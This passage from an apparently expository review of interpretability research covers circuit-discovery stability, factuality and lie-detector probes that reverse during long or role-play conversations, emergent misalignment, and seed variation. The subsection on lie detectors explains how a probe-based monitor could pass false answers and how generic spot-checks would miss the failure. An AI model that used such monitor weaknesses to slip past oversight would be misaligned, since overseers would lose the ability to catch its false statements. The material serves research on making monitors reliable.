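More data also can't help if the average is the wrong quantity to estimate. Suppose connection A has an effect of 0.204 on half of the prompts and none on the rest. Its average is again 0.102, and its standard deviation is also 0.102. With unlimited data, a researcher would know this average precisely, but no prompt shows an effect of that size.

Something like this seems to happen in IOI. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced a separate circuit for every prompt and grouped the circuits by similarity. In GPT-2 small, the circuits formed two clear groups, depending on whether the right answer was the first or second name in the sentence. Head 9.9, an attention head that copies the answer, took part in both groups but received very different signals in each. When the answer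 came second, earlier heads marked it as the second item of a pair, and head 9.9 responded to that mark. When the answer came first, this mechanism couldn't work, and the circuit relied on more general cues about repeated structure. A language model wrote the descriptions of these signals, so they are only suggestive, but the grouping doesn't depend on them. In Pythia-160M, the circuits grouped by the wording of the sentence instead.

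A standard search would return one circuit for all of these prompts, and its accuracy might not show that it combines separate circuits. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested this by mixing two unrelated tasks, addition and recalling which object was in which box, in one dataset. On a scale where 1 matches the full model, the addition circuit scored −0.17 on the boxes task, and the boxes circuit scored 0.12 on addition. A single circuit from the mixed data scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. It combined parts of the two separate circuits, which together contained 98% of its connections.

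They then varied the wording, complexity or subject matter within single tasks. Of 136 pairs of variants, only 43 produced circuits that each worked on the other's prompts. In 86 pairs, only one circuit transferred, and in seven, neither did. To address this, they group prompts by the pattern of their connection scores before averaging, then find a circuit for each group.

Different circuits don't always mean different mechanisms. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) gave five Pythia models a copying task and varied only how common the tokens were in the training data. The 75 circuits they extracted looked specialised, and those for rare tokens were larger. But connections found for only one frequency range also improved performance on the others. In every model above 70 million parameters, a core shared by most ranges recovered at least 99% of the circuits'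 performance. Repeated searches within the same range also gave different circuits that did the same job.

This negative result would mean little if the procedure could not detect a real difference, so Makou and colleagues tested it on small transformers they had trained to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. They confirmed by removing components that the two rules used different parts of the network, and the procedure found differences in both structure and function. On the copying task, the test could have missed advantages of about one to three percentage points.

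Running each circuit on the other's prompts reveals more than comparing their lists of connections. In Rai and colleagues' data, the median overlap was 0.54 for pairs that transferred in both directions, 0.55 for pairs that transferred in only one, and somewhat lower, at 0.45, for pairs that failed in both.

Mahale used a related test but found that one circuit's success on an example barely predicted another's, which counts against the idea that the circuits are interchangeable. But the smallest circuits were right only 51% of the time, about what guessing between the two names would give, so their disagreement isn't strong evidence of different mechanisms. The largest circuits were right about 95% of the time, which leaves few errors to compare.

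### Several circuits for one behaviour

Even with unlimited prompts, exact effects and a single mechanism, more than one circuit may fit the data. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough to check completely. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They tried every possible circuit in this network and found 85 that always gave the right answer. The neurons in each of these circuits could be read as logic gates in about 536 consistent ways on average.

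They enumerated the circuits rather than estimating them from scores, so sampling noise can't explain the result. They repeated this with networks of different sizes, and none had exactly one valid interpretation. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number of valid interpretations, at least up to four functions. They found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that told handwritten zeros from ones.

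These counts come from toy networks and a fairly permissive test. A circuit passed if it gave the right answers by itself, which doesn't show that the full network relies on it. Stricter criteria might rule many out. Evidence from language models has a similar limitation. As Joshi and colleagues point out, if behaviour changes when a circuit is removed, this shows that the removal has an effect on the tested prompts, but not that the behaviour could be located only in that circuit.

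Non-identifiability and high variance are easy to confuse, because both can give a researcher a different circuit on each attempt. Suppose connections P and Q carry the same signal, and the model answers correctly as long as either one works. A circuit with only P or only Q reproduces every answer, so testing more prompts can't distinguish the two. If sampling noise determines which one the search picks, it returns each about half of the time. If the software always picks the first connection on its list, say P, the circuits overlap perfectly across runs, although the circuit is no more identifiable than before.

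Connection A shows the reverse. Its true effect was above the cut-off, so the right answer was unique, but with 100 prompts the search still included it inconsistently. High variance might therefore reflect non-identifiability, but it can also come from small samples or a poor approximation. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge this about their own results, which they present as a symptom whose cause remains open.

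Redundancy like that of P and Q occurs in real models. Wang and colleagues found backup heads in GPT-2 small that start copying the right name only after someone removes the heads that normally do it. Removing components one at a time can therefore make an important head look dispensable, because its backup takes over during the measurement.

### A minimum standard or a distribution

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest that, at a minimum, a published circuit should be called stable only if its mean overlap exceeds 0.8 across at least 100 bootstrap resamples. Researchers could still publish circuits below this threshold, with a caveat about their structure.

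This standard is hard for their own circuits to meet. Seven of the eight combinations of model and task for which they list bootstrap results fall short, with overlaps from 0.33 to 0.69. The eighth, the agreement task in GPT-2 small, has an overlap of 1.00, but the circuit found with the default settings has only one connection.

Some newer methods select for stability during the search. In *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) used bootstrap resampling to select connections with consistent scores. Together with two other changes, this produced circuits that matched the full model better. The method in *Certified Circuits* (2026), tested on image classifiers, repeatedly deletes parts of the dataset and keeps a component only if its probability of being selected passes a threshold. It abstains on borderline components, which would be a sensible way to treat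 connection A at 100 prompts. But no such filter corrects a biased score, and a filter that uses only the selections can't distinguish a clear winner from a tie that the software always breaks the same way.

Méloux and colleagues also propose reporting a distribution over possible circuits instead of a single circuit. The set of circuits found by bootstrap resampling is a first approximation of that distribution. A similar method, *CIRCUS* (2026), counts how often each connection appears across a range of analysis settings and sorts the connections into core, contingent and noise. These frequencies depend on which settings the analyst included, so appearing in 90% of runs does not mean a connection has a 90% probability of belonging to the true circuit.

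A distribution over circuits keeps information that a pass mark discards, such as which connections appear together. If connections P and Q each appear in half of the circuits but never in the same one, they are probably substitutes. A connection that appears in half of the circuits regardless of which others are present is probably just near the cut-off. However, a distribution from mixed prompts can't reveal that the model uses different mechanisms for two kinds of prompt, because every resample contains both kinds. The researcher has to separate the prompts first, as Rai and colleagues do, and then resample within each group.

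A distribution would also show whether a circuit has a stable core. Méloux and colleagues varied the data and several settings to produce 330 circuits for the year task in GPT-2 small, then counted how often each connection appeared. Only 464 of the 32,491 possible connections appeared at all. Four were in more than 80% of the circuits, and the most frequent was in 91.5%. The Jaccard index counts every connection equally, so it can be low even when the few connections that matter most are always present. Méloux and colleagues accept that a measure weighted by importance might reveal such a core. They haven't shown that these four connections are enough to perform the task.

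Coarser descriptions of a circuit may also be more stable. When *CircuitKIT* (2026) compared whole components instead of individual connections, the average overlap across three seeds was between 0.80 and 0.92 for all twelve combinations of model and task. Three seeds is a small sample, however, and two circuits can contain the same heads but connect them differently.

The main evidence of instability is also narrow. Méloux and colleagues studied three tasks with simple right answers and models of at most about a billion parameters, and they computed exact effects only for GPT-2 small. On IOI, the Llama circuits varied more than those in GPT-2, with bootstrap overlaps of 0.39 and 0.34 compared with 0.67, but two model families are too few to establish a trend with size. The experiments also don't show how stable a circuit would be for open-ended writing or long reasoning, where it is harder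 to decide which outputs count as the same behaviour.

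## If a factuality direction flips during a conversation, has the probe failed?

Most of the circuit studies used prompts of one or two sentences. In a chat, the prompt grows with every message, and a researcher can track how a frozen probe's scores change along the way. Lampinen, Li and colleagues at Google DeepMind did this with a factuality probe in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026). By the end of some conversations, the probe scored false answers about the conversation's topic as more factual than true ones.

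### Scoring both answers to a question

They worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B, a chat model from Google. A language model wrote yes/no questions and then rewrote each one so that the opposite answer became true. This gave balanced sets, in which "yes" and "no" were right equally often, so a probe couldn't succeed just by recognising one of the two words. Some questions were generic, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. Others concerned the topic of a particular conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (Qualia are subjective conscious experiences.)

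For each question, the researchers supplied "Yes" as the model's answer, then "No", and recorded the activation at that word each time. They could therefore see how the model represents both answers, including the one it wouldn't have given. They trained a logistic regression on 90% of the generic questions to separate factual answers from non-factual ones. Its score for answer a to question q is φ(q, a), which is positive when the probe classes the answer as factual. The margin score adds up the differences between the two answers:

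margin = Σᵢ [φ(qᵢ, aᵢ⁺) − φ(qᵢ, aᵢ⁻)]

Here aᵢ⁺ is the factual answer to question i and aᵢ⁻ is the other answer. The numbers below are invented. As in the researchers' work, "No" counts as the factual answer to the question about qualia.

| Situation | Score for "No" | Score for "Yes" | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the conversation | 2 | −3 | 5 |
| Later, if both scores fall by 4 | −2 | −7 | 5 |
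| Later, if the order reverses | −1 | 1 | −2 |

If both scores fall by the same amount, the margin stays the same, even though the probe may class both answers as non-factual. This is useful because scores for all answers drifted downwards in one of the conversations. A margin near zero means that the probe no longer separates the answers, while a clearly negative one means that it still separates them but scores the non-factual answers higher. Because the margin is summed over questions, large changes on a few questions can make it negative even if the answers to the others keep their order.

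### Opposite day

In a preliminary experiment, Lampinen and colleagues told the model that it was opposite day and it should reverse its answers. They then gave two example questions with false answers, including one that had the model agree that the Earth is larger than the sun. After these three exchanges, the probe scored false answers to new science questions above true ones. The model's answers also reversed, and its accuracy on generic facts fell from 99.0% to 11.8%. A probe trained in the same way on ethics questions reversed too.

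The researchers suspected that the probe had learned which answer the model is supposed to give. Developers train chat models to answer truthfully, so in an ordinary chat this is also the factual answer, and the training data couldn't separate the two. To see why, let T be +1 for a factual answer and −1 for a non-factual one, let N be +1 for the expected answer and −1 for the other, and suppose the probe's score is T + βN. In an ordinary chat, T = N, so a factual answer scores 1 + β and a non-factual one −(1 + β), and any positive β gives perfect accuracy. On opposite day, the expected answer is the non-factual one, so N = −T and a factual answer scores 1 − β. The order reverses only if β is greater than 1, that is, if the probe relies more on what is expected than on what is true.

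To remove this ambiguity, they retrained the probe on two versions of every generic training question, one with an empty prompt and one after the opposite-day prompt. They labelled both by the actual facts. A direction that follows the expected answer fails on half of this training data, so the retrained probe should have a β close to zero. They used the retrained probe for the main experiments.

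### What flipped and what stayed

The researchers then replayed two finished conversations to Gemma as if it had taken part in them. One was a published conversation with another model about its consciousness. In the other, the model describes the spiritual power of chakras (energy centres of the body in some Indian traditions) and ends up calling itself a god. They chose this more extreme script partly because its questions have less ambiguous answers. Whether a language model has experiences is disputed, so a changed answer about qualia is weaker evidence of a factual error than one about chakras.

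In both conversations, generic facts roughly kept their margin, while the margin for questions on the topic became negative. Gemma's own answers changed in a similar way:

| Questions | Correct with an empty prompt | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakra conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | – |
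| Chakras | 77.8% | – | 0% |

The question sets on each topic may be small. The consciousness figures, for example, match 19 and then 8 correct answers out of 22. But even with few questions, a fall from 77.8% to zero is hard to attribute to chance.

The difference between generic and topical questions also rules out a simple change of coordinates. If the conversation had only rotated the activations so that the factuality axis reversed, the generic questions would have flipped too. But at the same point in the same conversation, the probe orders the answers correctly for a question about the vacuum of space and incorrectly for one about chakras.

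A similar reversal appeared when the researchers held the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself, repeating the user's messages as closely as possible, instead of replaying another model's words. The reversal began about a third of the way through the layers, as soon as a probe could decode factuality reliably, and persisted in later layers. An unsupervised method, which uses no labels and looks for a direction that gives consistent signals on yes/no questions, was no more robust. After a conversation, it often did worse than chance even on generic facts.

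Model size seems to matter. The 12B version of Gemma 3 showed a similar but somewhat weaker effect, and the 4B version showed little change on the topical questions. Smaller models may make less use of a long context. Alibaba's Qwen3 14B also reversed on opposite day, but it answered only 52.2% of the consciousness questions correctly before any conversation, so the researchers had no reliable baseline for measuring a flip on those questions.

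The effect of steering also depended on context. Lampinen and colleagues steered the model with a different direction, found at the token just before the answer. When the prompt was otherwise empty, this pushed the model towards "Yes". After the chakra conversation, the same push made "No" more likely on the chakra questions. In the consciousness conversation, its effect stayed roughly the same throughout. An engineer who tested the intervention only on the consciousness conversation would not have learned that it could have the opposite effect in the chakra conversation.

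### Did the probe ever measure factuality?

Perhaps the retrained probe reversed because it still measured something that usually, but not always, accompanies factuality. That would be a failure of construct validity, which high accuracy can't rule out. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) gives an example from restaurant reviews, where praise for the food often accompanies praise for the service. One probe scores reviews 1 for good service and 0 for bad. A second probe adds 0.5 to that score if the food was good, so it gives 1 or 1.5 for good service and 0 or 0.5 for bad. Both probes rank every review with good service above every review with bad service, but changing whether a review praises the food changes only the second probe's score.

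Klein found the same problem in real probes. When food and service ratings agreed in 90% of the training reviews, edits that changed only the food rating also moved the probes' service scores. Across equally accurate probes on one model, the shift ranged from 54% to 83% of the distance between good and bad service. Most of the systematic effect disappeared when the training data no longer linked the two ratings.

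Opposite-day retraining separates factuality from only one other property, whether an answer is the one the user asked for. In the chakra conversation, a factual answer also contradicts what the model has apparently been saying for several turns. Neither the empty prompts nor the opposite-day prompts contained such a long-held position, so the probe could have learned to favour consistency with it.

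Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, reports a similar result for a probe trained to predict whether the first answer in a chat is correct. On Qwen2.5-7B, the frozen probe's score rose when the model switched to the right answer after the user's next message, but it also rose when the model kept a wrong one. Tran concludes that the score is associated with persistence rather than truth. The pattern held on new questions for that model but not for four others, so it doesn't establish what factuality probes measure in general.

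Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*. They tested eight earlier truth and deception probes on models playing flat-earthers, medieval physicians and other characters with false beliefs. They placed both the true answer and the character's answer after the same instruction to play the character, so the instruction couldn't reveal which answer was true. They also ran a compliance test, in which the correct answer broke a formatting rule and a wrong answer followed it. For example, they paired a request for 7 + 6 in square brackets with either (13) or [11].

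The table shows their results for four probes on Gemma 3 27B, the same model Lampinen and colleagues used. Each number is an AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true answer scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. Chance is 0.5, and 0 means every false answer scores higher than every true one.

| Training data for the probe | True answers from the assistant, false ones from the character | Both answers given as the character | Compliance test |
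|---|---|---|---|
| Facts after instructions to be honest or untruthful | 0.982 | 0.201 | 0.000 |
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.735 | 0.668 | 0.035 |
| Truthful and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.885 | 0.934 | 0.989 |
| True and false statements, plus forced-opposite questions | 0.945 | 0.900 | 0.988 |

The last row is von Klinski and colleagues' own probe. Its forced-opposite questions include an instruction, such as "always answer with No", that makes the obedient answer false. Across three models, it was the only probe whose average never fell below 0.900 in either setting with characters. Some earlier probes were therefore tracking something other than truth, and better training data produced a direction that tracked truth much more closely.

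The remedy closely resembles opposite-day retraining, which did not stop Lampinen and colleagues' probe from reversing. Von Klinski and colleagues used single questions instead of long conversations, which may explain the difference. They also recorded activations at the end of the reply, not at the word "Yes" or "No". Their average score was high, but the probe did worse on some characters. On Gemma 3 27B, with both answers given as the character, it scored only 0.843 for a coach who teaches that thoughts shape reality, perhaps the closest match to the chakra script. It scored 0.693 for a wizard from the Harry Potter books. These results don't show whether the new probe would keep working in a long conversation about chakras.

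### A representation that follows the role

Lampinen and colleagues prefer another explanation, that the model's representation changes with the role it is playing. Their best evidence comes from a scripted argument between two copies of a language model, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it. As Gemma processed the messages, the margin for the consciousness questions went back and forth depending on which side Gemma was playing. The speaker changed from one message to the next, but the facts under discussion stayed the same and both sides of the argument remained in the context.

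Stories changed Gemma's factuality scores much less than the conversations did. Scores for related questions hardly moved after Gemma had apparently written a science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun, and moved somewhat more after a story about a language model becoming conscious. This suggests that false statements in the context are not enough to cause a reversal, since the stories contained them too. One difference is that the model is openly pretending when it writes a story, whereas in the chakra conversation it makes the strange claims in its own voice. However, the researchers tried only two stories, which also differ from the conversations in other ways.

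A change of role can also undo some of the effect. At the end of the chakra conversation, the researchers added an exchange in which the user asks the model to review its answers and the model criticises them. The margin for the chakra questions moved a long way back towards the correct order but did not become positive. Unexpectedly, the margin for generic facts also shrank, while accuracy on those questions stayed at 94.8%. The probe's scores can therefore change without a matching change in the model's answers.

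Roles probably don't explain every shift caused by context, because some shifts follow text that gives the model no obvious role to play. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) reports that even text irrelevant to whether a sentence is true can noticeably shift the sentence's position along a truth direction.

Role-play also doesn't always have such a large effect on a truth probe. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B play historical figures such as Charles Darwin. With a detailed prompt, the model identified itself as the right person every time. Scores for false claims that the person would have accepted rose somewhat relative to other false claims, which fits the role-play account, but stayed well below those typical of true statements.

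Part of the disagreement might come from how the two studies presented the claims. Lampinen and colleagues recorded activations while the model was answering, whereas Sturgeon and colleagues put most of their claims in the user's message. But Sturgeon and colleagues' results changed little when they moved the claims to the model's side of the conversation, so the conversation's length, the choice of model or the probe's training data may matter more.

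### Could the model's beliefs have changed?

The results are also consistent with the conversation having persuaded the model. Its answers changed along with its representations, and the change was mostly confined to the topic, as it would be if the model had been persuaded on one subject. But Lampinen and colleagues give one reason to prefer the role-play account, which is that a belief would not reverse with every change of speaker.

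Sturgeon and colleagues offer a more direct way to distinguish a role from a belief. They write a false claim into the model's side of the conversation, reply "Are you sure? Many experts disagree", and check whether the model defends it. They also ask questions whose answers depend on the claim, to see whether the model reasons from it. The table compares three kinds of extra training on Llama 3.3 70B. The shift in probe score is measured on a scale where false statements average 0 and true ones average 1.

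| Extra training | Shift in probe score for false claims | Defends the claim | Reasons from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample answers in character | +0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| A fuller method for training character | +0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Narrow harmful data that causes broad misbehaviour | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Training on harmful data, which produces emergent misalignment, raised the probe scores most for claims that deny or praise historical atrocities. A model trained only on sample answers speaks fluently as Darwin but usually gives up Darwin's errors when challenged. The models given harmful data or fuller character training defend false claims much more often, even though the character training shifted the probe scores less than half as far as the harmful data did. Behaviour under challenge and probe scores are therefore separate evidence, and a case for changed beliefs would be much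 stronger with both.

Lampinen and colleagues didn't run these tests after their conversations, so they can't rule out a deeper change. In their main design, they also recorded activations after supplying the answer, so those activations couldn't have caused the model to choose it. They do intervene before an answer in the steering experiment, but on a different direction. They acknowledge that asking the question may itself change the role the model is playing, that they studied few conversations, and that they didn't identify the mechanism.

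All three explanations predict a negative margin, so the margin alone can't tell us which is right. A useful test would be to train a probe on many roles and topics, then apply it to conversations left out of its training. If it scored true answers above false ones throughout, the model would still be encoding the facts, and the original probe would have been measuring something else. If it failed too, the role-play account would become more plausible, though a better probe might still exist. Von Klinski and colleagues' results suggest that a direction that works across many roles may exist, at least in short exchanges.

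### Sparse autoencoders and the order of text

Sparse autoencoders face a similar problem, because researchers usually give each feature one label and apply it wherever the feature is active. Lampinen and colleagues warn that a feature's meaning may not stay the same throughout a conversation. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, had already identified a related assumption in how these autoencoders are trained. The standard objective is a sum over tokens,

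Σₜ [‖xₜ − Dzₜ‖² + λR(zₜ)]

where xₜ is the activation at token t, zₜ lists the feature strengths and R is the sparsity penalty. No term connects one token with another. In statistical terms, this amounts to assuming that the strengths at each token are independent draws from one fixed distribution:

P(z₁, …, z_T) = P(z₁) · P(z₂) · … · P(z_T)

The assumption has two unlikely consequences for language. A feature for Australia would be no more likely to activate on the next word of a paragraph about Canberra than anywhere else, and the typical number of active features would be the same at the fifth word as at the five-hundredth. Lubana and colleagues measured activations in two language models and found neither pattern. The number of dimensions needed to describe the activations rose steadily with position in the text, and the preceding 500 tokens could account for up to 80% of the variance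 in an activation.

Their alternative, Temporal Feature Analysis, splits each activation into a predictable part and a novel part:

1. Use attention, a learned weighted average, to predict as much of the current activation as possible from earlier ones.
2. Subtract this prediction from the activation.
3. Describe the remainder with a few features from a dictionary, as an ordinary sparse autoencoder would.

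Only the novel part has to be sparse and independent from token to token. On Gemma 2 2B, the method reconstructed activations about as well as ordinary autoencoders. It explained 79% of the variance on web text, the same as the best of them. The novel part still contained features that people could label, such as one for slang.

The predictable part captured structure that ordinary autoencoders mostly missed. In 50 synthetic stories, it stayed similar across the words of one event and changed when the next event began. In "The old man the boat", where readers tend to take "man" for a noun, it grouped the words by the correct reading, with "man" as the verb. In chats, it separated the user's words from the assistant's, which is the kind of information a model would need to follow a role.

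The most informative test used a list of words produced by a random walk on a small graph. The model couldn't have learned this graph in training, but the predictable part arranged the words in the graph's shape. When the researchers replaced the current word's representation with another word's, the model's next-word predictions changed as the graph implied for four of the nine words. No other type of code allowed such edits. This result is better evidence than the smooth paths the method draws through conversations, because an average over earlier activations tends to change slowly whatever the model is doing.

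Temporal Feature Analysis still assumes that the novel part is independent over time, and it worked less well in a late layer of Llama. It also uses one fixed dictionary for the whole text, so the context can affect which features are active but not what each direction stands for. Lubana and colleagues' chat experiment used only the first 350 tokens of each conversation, often a single exchange, and didn't test whether the method would help with a factuality direction that reverses after many turns. In *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues also say ordinary autoencoders learn narrow, token-specific features because they ignore the order of text, which gives that diagnosis some independent support.

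### What a lie detector needs

Suppose a company stops a chatbot whenever a probe gives its answer a negative factuality score. In the invented example, the probe at first scores "No" at 2 and "Yes" at −3, and the monitor works as intended. After the reversal, "No" scores −1 and "Yes" scores 1, so the monitor stops the true answer and lets the false one through. This could happen just when the chatbot has started to say false things and the company most needs the monitor.

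Testing the probe during the conversation with questions whose answers are known could give false reassurance if the questions are generic. In Lampinen and colleagues' results, generic facts kept their order while the topical questions reversed, so the probe would pass a check on the speed of sound. The test questions would have to concern the topic of the conversation, where the company may not know the right answers in advance.

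Better training data may help more. *Telling FIBS* (2026) reports that probes trained on a broad collection of falsehoods worked well as monitors on larger models. But a probe that is nearly perfect on familiar kinds of data can perform worse than chance on unfamiliar ones, as *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) notes. Klein recommends that researchers name the properties a probe might detect instead of its target and test for each one. For factuality, these would include obedience, likelihood and agreement with the current role. The tests would also need to cover long conversations in which a model drifts from its usual assistant persona.

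Whether the reversal is an error also depends on what the probe is supposed to detect. Von Klinski and colleagues define a lie as a statement that contradicts what the default assistant would consistently say. By this definition, a false claim made in character is a lie, and a probe that follows the character has failed. They chose it for safety reasons, because the user reads the same falsehood whatever the cause. If a lie instead requires the speaker to believe the opposite at that moment, and the model's representation follows its role, the same probe might be working correctly.

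A scientist studying how context changes a model can keep the probe frozen as a fixed reference. The reversal then shows that the relation between the probe's direction and the facts depends on the conversation. Retraining the probe on topical questions after every turn might keep its accuracy high, which would be useful for monitoring, but the scientist would then need to compare successive probes to notice any change.

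## Should differences between separately trained models be averaged away?

A long conversation changes a model's activations but not its weights, while retraining with a new seed changes both. Averaging over seeds treats the differences between the resulting models as noise. Biderman and colleagues want researchers to choose openly which kinds of variation their explanation should cover, and then to test those choices, though they don't object to averaging itself.

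One example is data attribution, which looks for the training texts most responsible for a behaviour. Texts that a model sees late in training influence it more, so the result depends on whether the researcher holds the training order fixed. One kind of method estimates what would happen if someone reshuffled the texts and trained again. Another estimates how much each text influenced this particular model, given the order in which it saw them. A researcher deciding which texts to leave out of future models needs the first kind, while a company investigating a harmful answer from its chatbot needs the second, because it wants to explain the model that gave the answer.

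Biderman and colleagues also say that a theory should describe mechanisms at a level that doesn't vary between runs. If a different neuron does the same job in each run, then "neuron 347 in layer 8 detects indirect objects" describes a chance feature of one run. This advice works only if the mechanisms match at some level, and models from different runs sometimes don't even follow the same rule.

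### Runs that fall into groups

An average describes a set of runs well when they scatter around one typical value. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) studied a case where they don't, the range of sizes at which models first acquire an ability. They trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 seeds for each model size. At many sizes, the runs split into one group that handled the longer numbers well and another that handled them badly.

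If a fraction p of runs succeed, the average score is

mean = p · (average of successful runs) + (1 − p) · (average of failed runs)

Suppose failed runs score 0% and successful ones 90%. If a larger model raises the chance of success from 40% to 60%, the mean rises from 36% to 54%, although no run scores near either figure. The most common score jumps from 0% to 90%. Someone who trained one model of each size could easily mistake this change in odds for a sudden breakthrough. In Zhao and colleagues' addition models, the most common score jumped at a certain size, while the share of successful runs mostly grew gradually.

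Training a large language model 80 times would have cost too much, so they approximated it with the half-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-0.5B. They gave its last attention layer and its output layer new random weights, then continued training on different mixes of news text and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, using 80 random seeds for each mix.

| Exam questions in the mix | Exam accuracy across 80 runs |
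|---|---|
| 5% | Most runs near 0% |
| 10% | One group near 0%, another at 25% or more |
| Over 20% | All runs around 25% or more |

Guessing gives 25%, so the two groups differ mainly in whether the model had learned to answer in the multiple-choice format, and much less in what it knew. The split also appeared in a continuous measure, the probability that the model gave to correct answers, so it isn't just a result of marking answers right or wrong. But the distribution of training loss across the 80 runs had a single smooth peak, so a developer who watched only the loss would have thought the seeds were interchangeable.

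The 80 runs are a substitute for full retraining and may differ from it, because they shared most of their starting weights. The split also depended on model size. With the same 10% mix, a model three times as large scored around 25% or more in every run.

### Do the groups differ inside?

Earlier work had already connected such groups to the models' weights. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, compared copies of BERT, an early language model from Google, that had received the same extra training with different seeds. One task was to decide whether a sentence follows from another. Some copies relied on shared words, a shortcut that accepts "The dog was scared by the cat" as a consequence of "The dog scared the cat". To compare two copies with weights θ_A and θ_B, the researchers mixed them in varying proportions:

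θ_α = αθ_A + (1 − α)θ_B

Mixtures of two copies with the same strategy still worked well on ordinary test sentences. When the strategies differed, error tended to rise for mixtures midway between the two copies. The same rise can appear between a network and a copy of it with reordered neurons, even though both give the same answers. But here the groups got different sentences wrong, which reordering can't cause.

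Training data can determine whether the random seed matters. In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) trained small language models to turn statements into questions. The correct rule moves the main clause's auxiliary verb to the front, so "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" becomes "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" A model that moves the first auxiliary verb instead produces "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" The questions in the training data fitted both rules, and the models from all 50 seeds got perfect scores on examples similar to that data.

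When the rest of the data contained no sentences with a clause in the middle, like the one about the unicorn, all 50 runs, each with a different seed, failed to learn the correct rule. With some other mixtures of sentence types, the result depended on the seed. Some runs stabilized at either 0% or 100% accuracy on sentences that separate the rules, while others kept switching between the two. The kind of network was the same in each case, so whether the seed mattered depended on the training data.

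Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, asked whether the model's internal activity reveals which group it belongs to. They trained 270 small transformers to judge strings of parentheses, using 18 combinations of settings with 15 seeds each. Every training string was consistent with two rules:

- **Counting:** the string has as many opening as closing parentheses.
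- **Nesting:** the counts are equal, and no closing parenthesis comes before its partner.

The string "())(" passes the counting rule because it has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, but it fails the nesting rule. All 270 models reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings. On 1,000 strings like "())(", one group of models followed the counting rule, another followed the nesting rule, and a small third group looked only at the first symbol. The number of layers and the penalty on large weights influenced the outcome most, but the random seed also mattered.

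The researchers then examined attention using only familiar strings. In some models, certain heads distinguished the positions where closing parentheses up to that point outnumbered opening ones. Models with such a head usually followed the nesting rule on the new strings, so a difference between models with no visible effect on familiar strings predicted how they would behave on unfamiliar ones.

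Some of the heads predicted a behaviour they didn't cause. When Li and colleagues forced all heads to spread their attention evenly, models with one type of head became worse at the nesting rule. Models with the other, more common type became better at it, so those heads had been hindering them. The same change lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, so an analyst who tested the heads only on those strings could easily have dismissed them as irrelevant.

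These are tiny models trained on artificial tasks, and Li and colleagues expect random variation to matter less in larger ones. But the results are a good reason to plot every seed before averaging. If the runs form two groups, the useful findings are what each group does and how often it occurs.

### What comes back in every run

Other evidence suggests that much of a model's internal organisation recurs. Tigges and colleagues (2024) followed several circuits through the training of Pythia models of different sizes. According to Biderman and colleagues, the general mechanisms stayed the same, while the neurons involved fluctuated considerably. The circuits also formed at similar points in training across sizes. However, Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, note that the Pythia circuit for indirect object identification was consistent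 across sizes but differed from the one in GPT-2.

For differences between seeds, more direct evidence comes from *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, in which Sean Trott studied nine seeds of each of four Pythia sizes. Trott looked for attention heads that focus on the immediately preceding token. If A(i, j) is the share of attention that a head directs from token i to token j, its score on a sentence of n tokens is

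R = (1/(n − 1)) · Σᵢ A(i, i − 1), for i from 2 to n

A score of 1 means that all the attention goes to the previous token. In all four model sizes, the best head's score rose sharply after roughly 1,000 training steps, or about 2 billion tokens. The curves had an average correlation of 0.99 between two seeds of the same size and 0.95 between models of different sizes. Any two curves that start low, rise once and level off will correlate strongly, so the shared starting time of the rise is better evidence of similarity than these correlations.

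The heads' location was less consistent. In Pythia-14M, the smallest model, they tended to form in layer 3 or layer 4, depending on the seed. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) looked in the same nine seeds for heads that help distinguish the meanings of an ambiguous word. Biderman and colleagues report that the layer of the most important heads also varied in that study.

Trott suggests separating several ways in which two circuits can be the same. They may perform the same function, form at the same time, occupy the same position, interact with other components in the same way, or correspond to the same region of weight or activation space. The previous-token heads matched in timing but only partly in position. Trott did not test their function, which matters because Li and colleagues found that heads with similar attention patterns can help a rule in one model and hinder it in another.

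The two bodies of evidence may be compatible. Attending to the previous word helps with almost any text, so training favors it in every run. Counting and nesting gave the same training score, so chance and the training settings could determine which one a model learned. If this explanation is right, models trained from different seeds should be most alike in the mechanisms that clearly improve the training score, and differ most where several solutions score equally well.

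### Clock or pizza?

Two separately trained models that give the same answers may work differently, or they may differ only by a rotation of their internal coordinates. The best-studied example is modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like hours on a clock, so five hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock.

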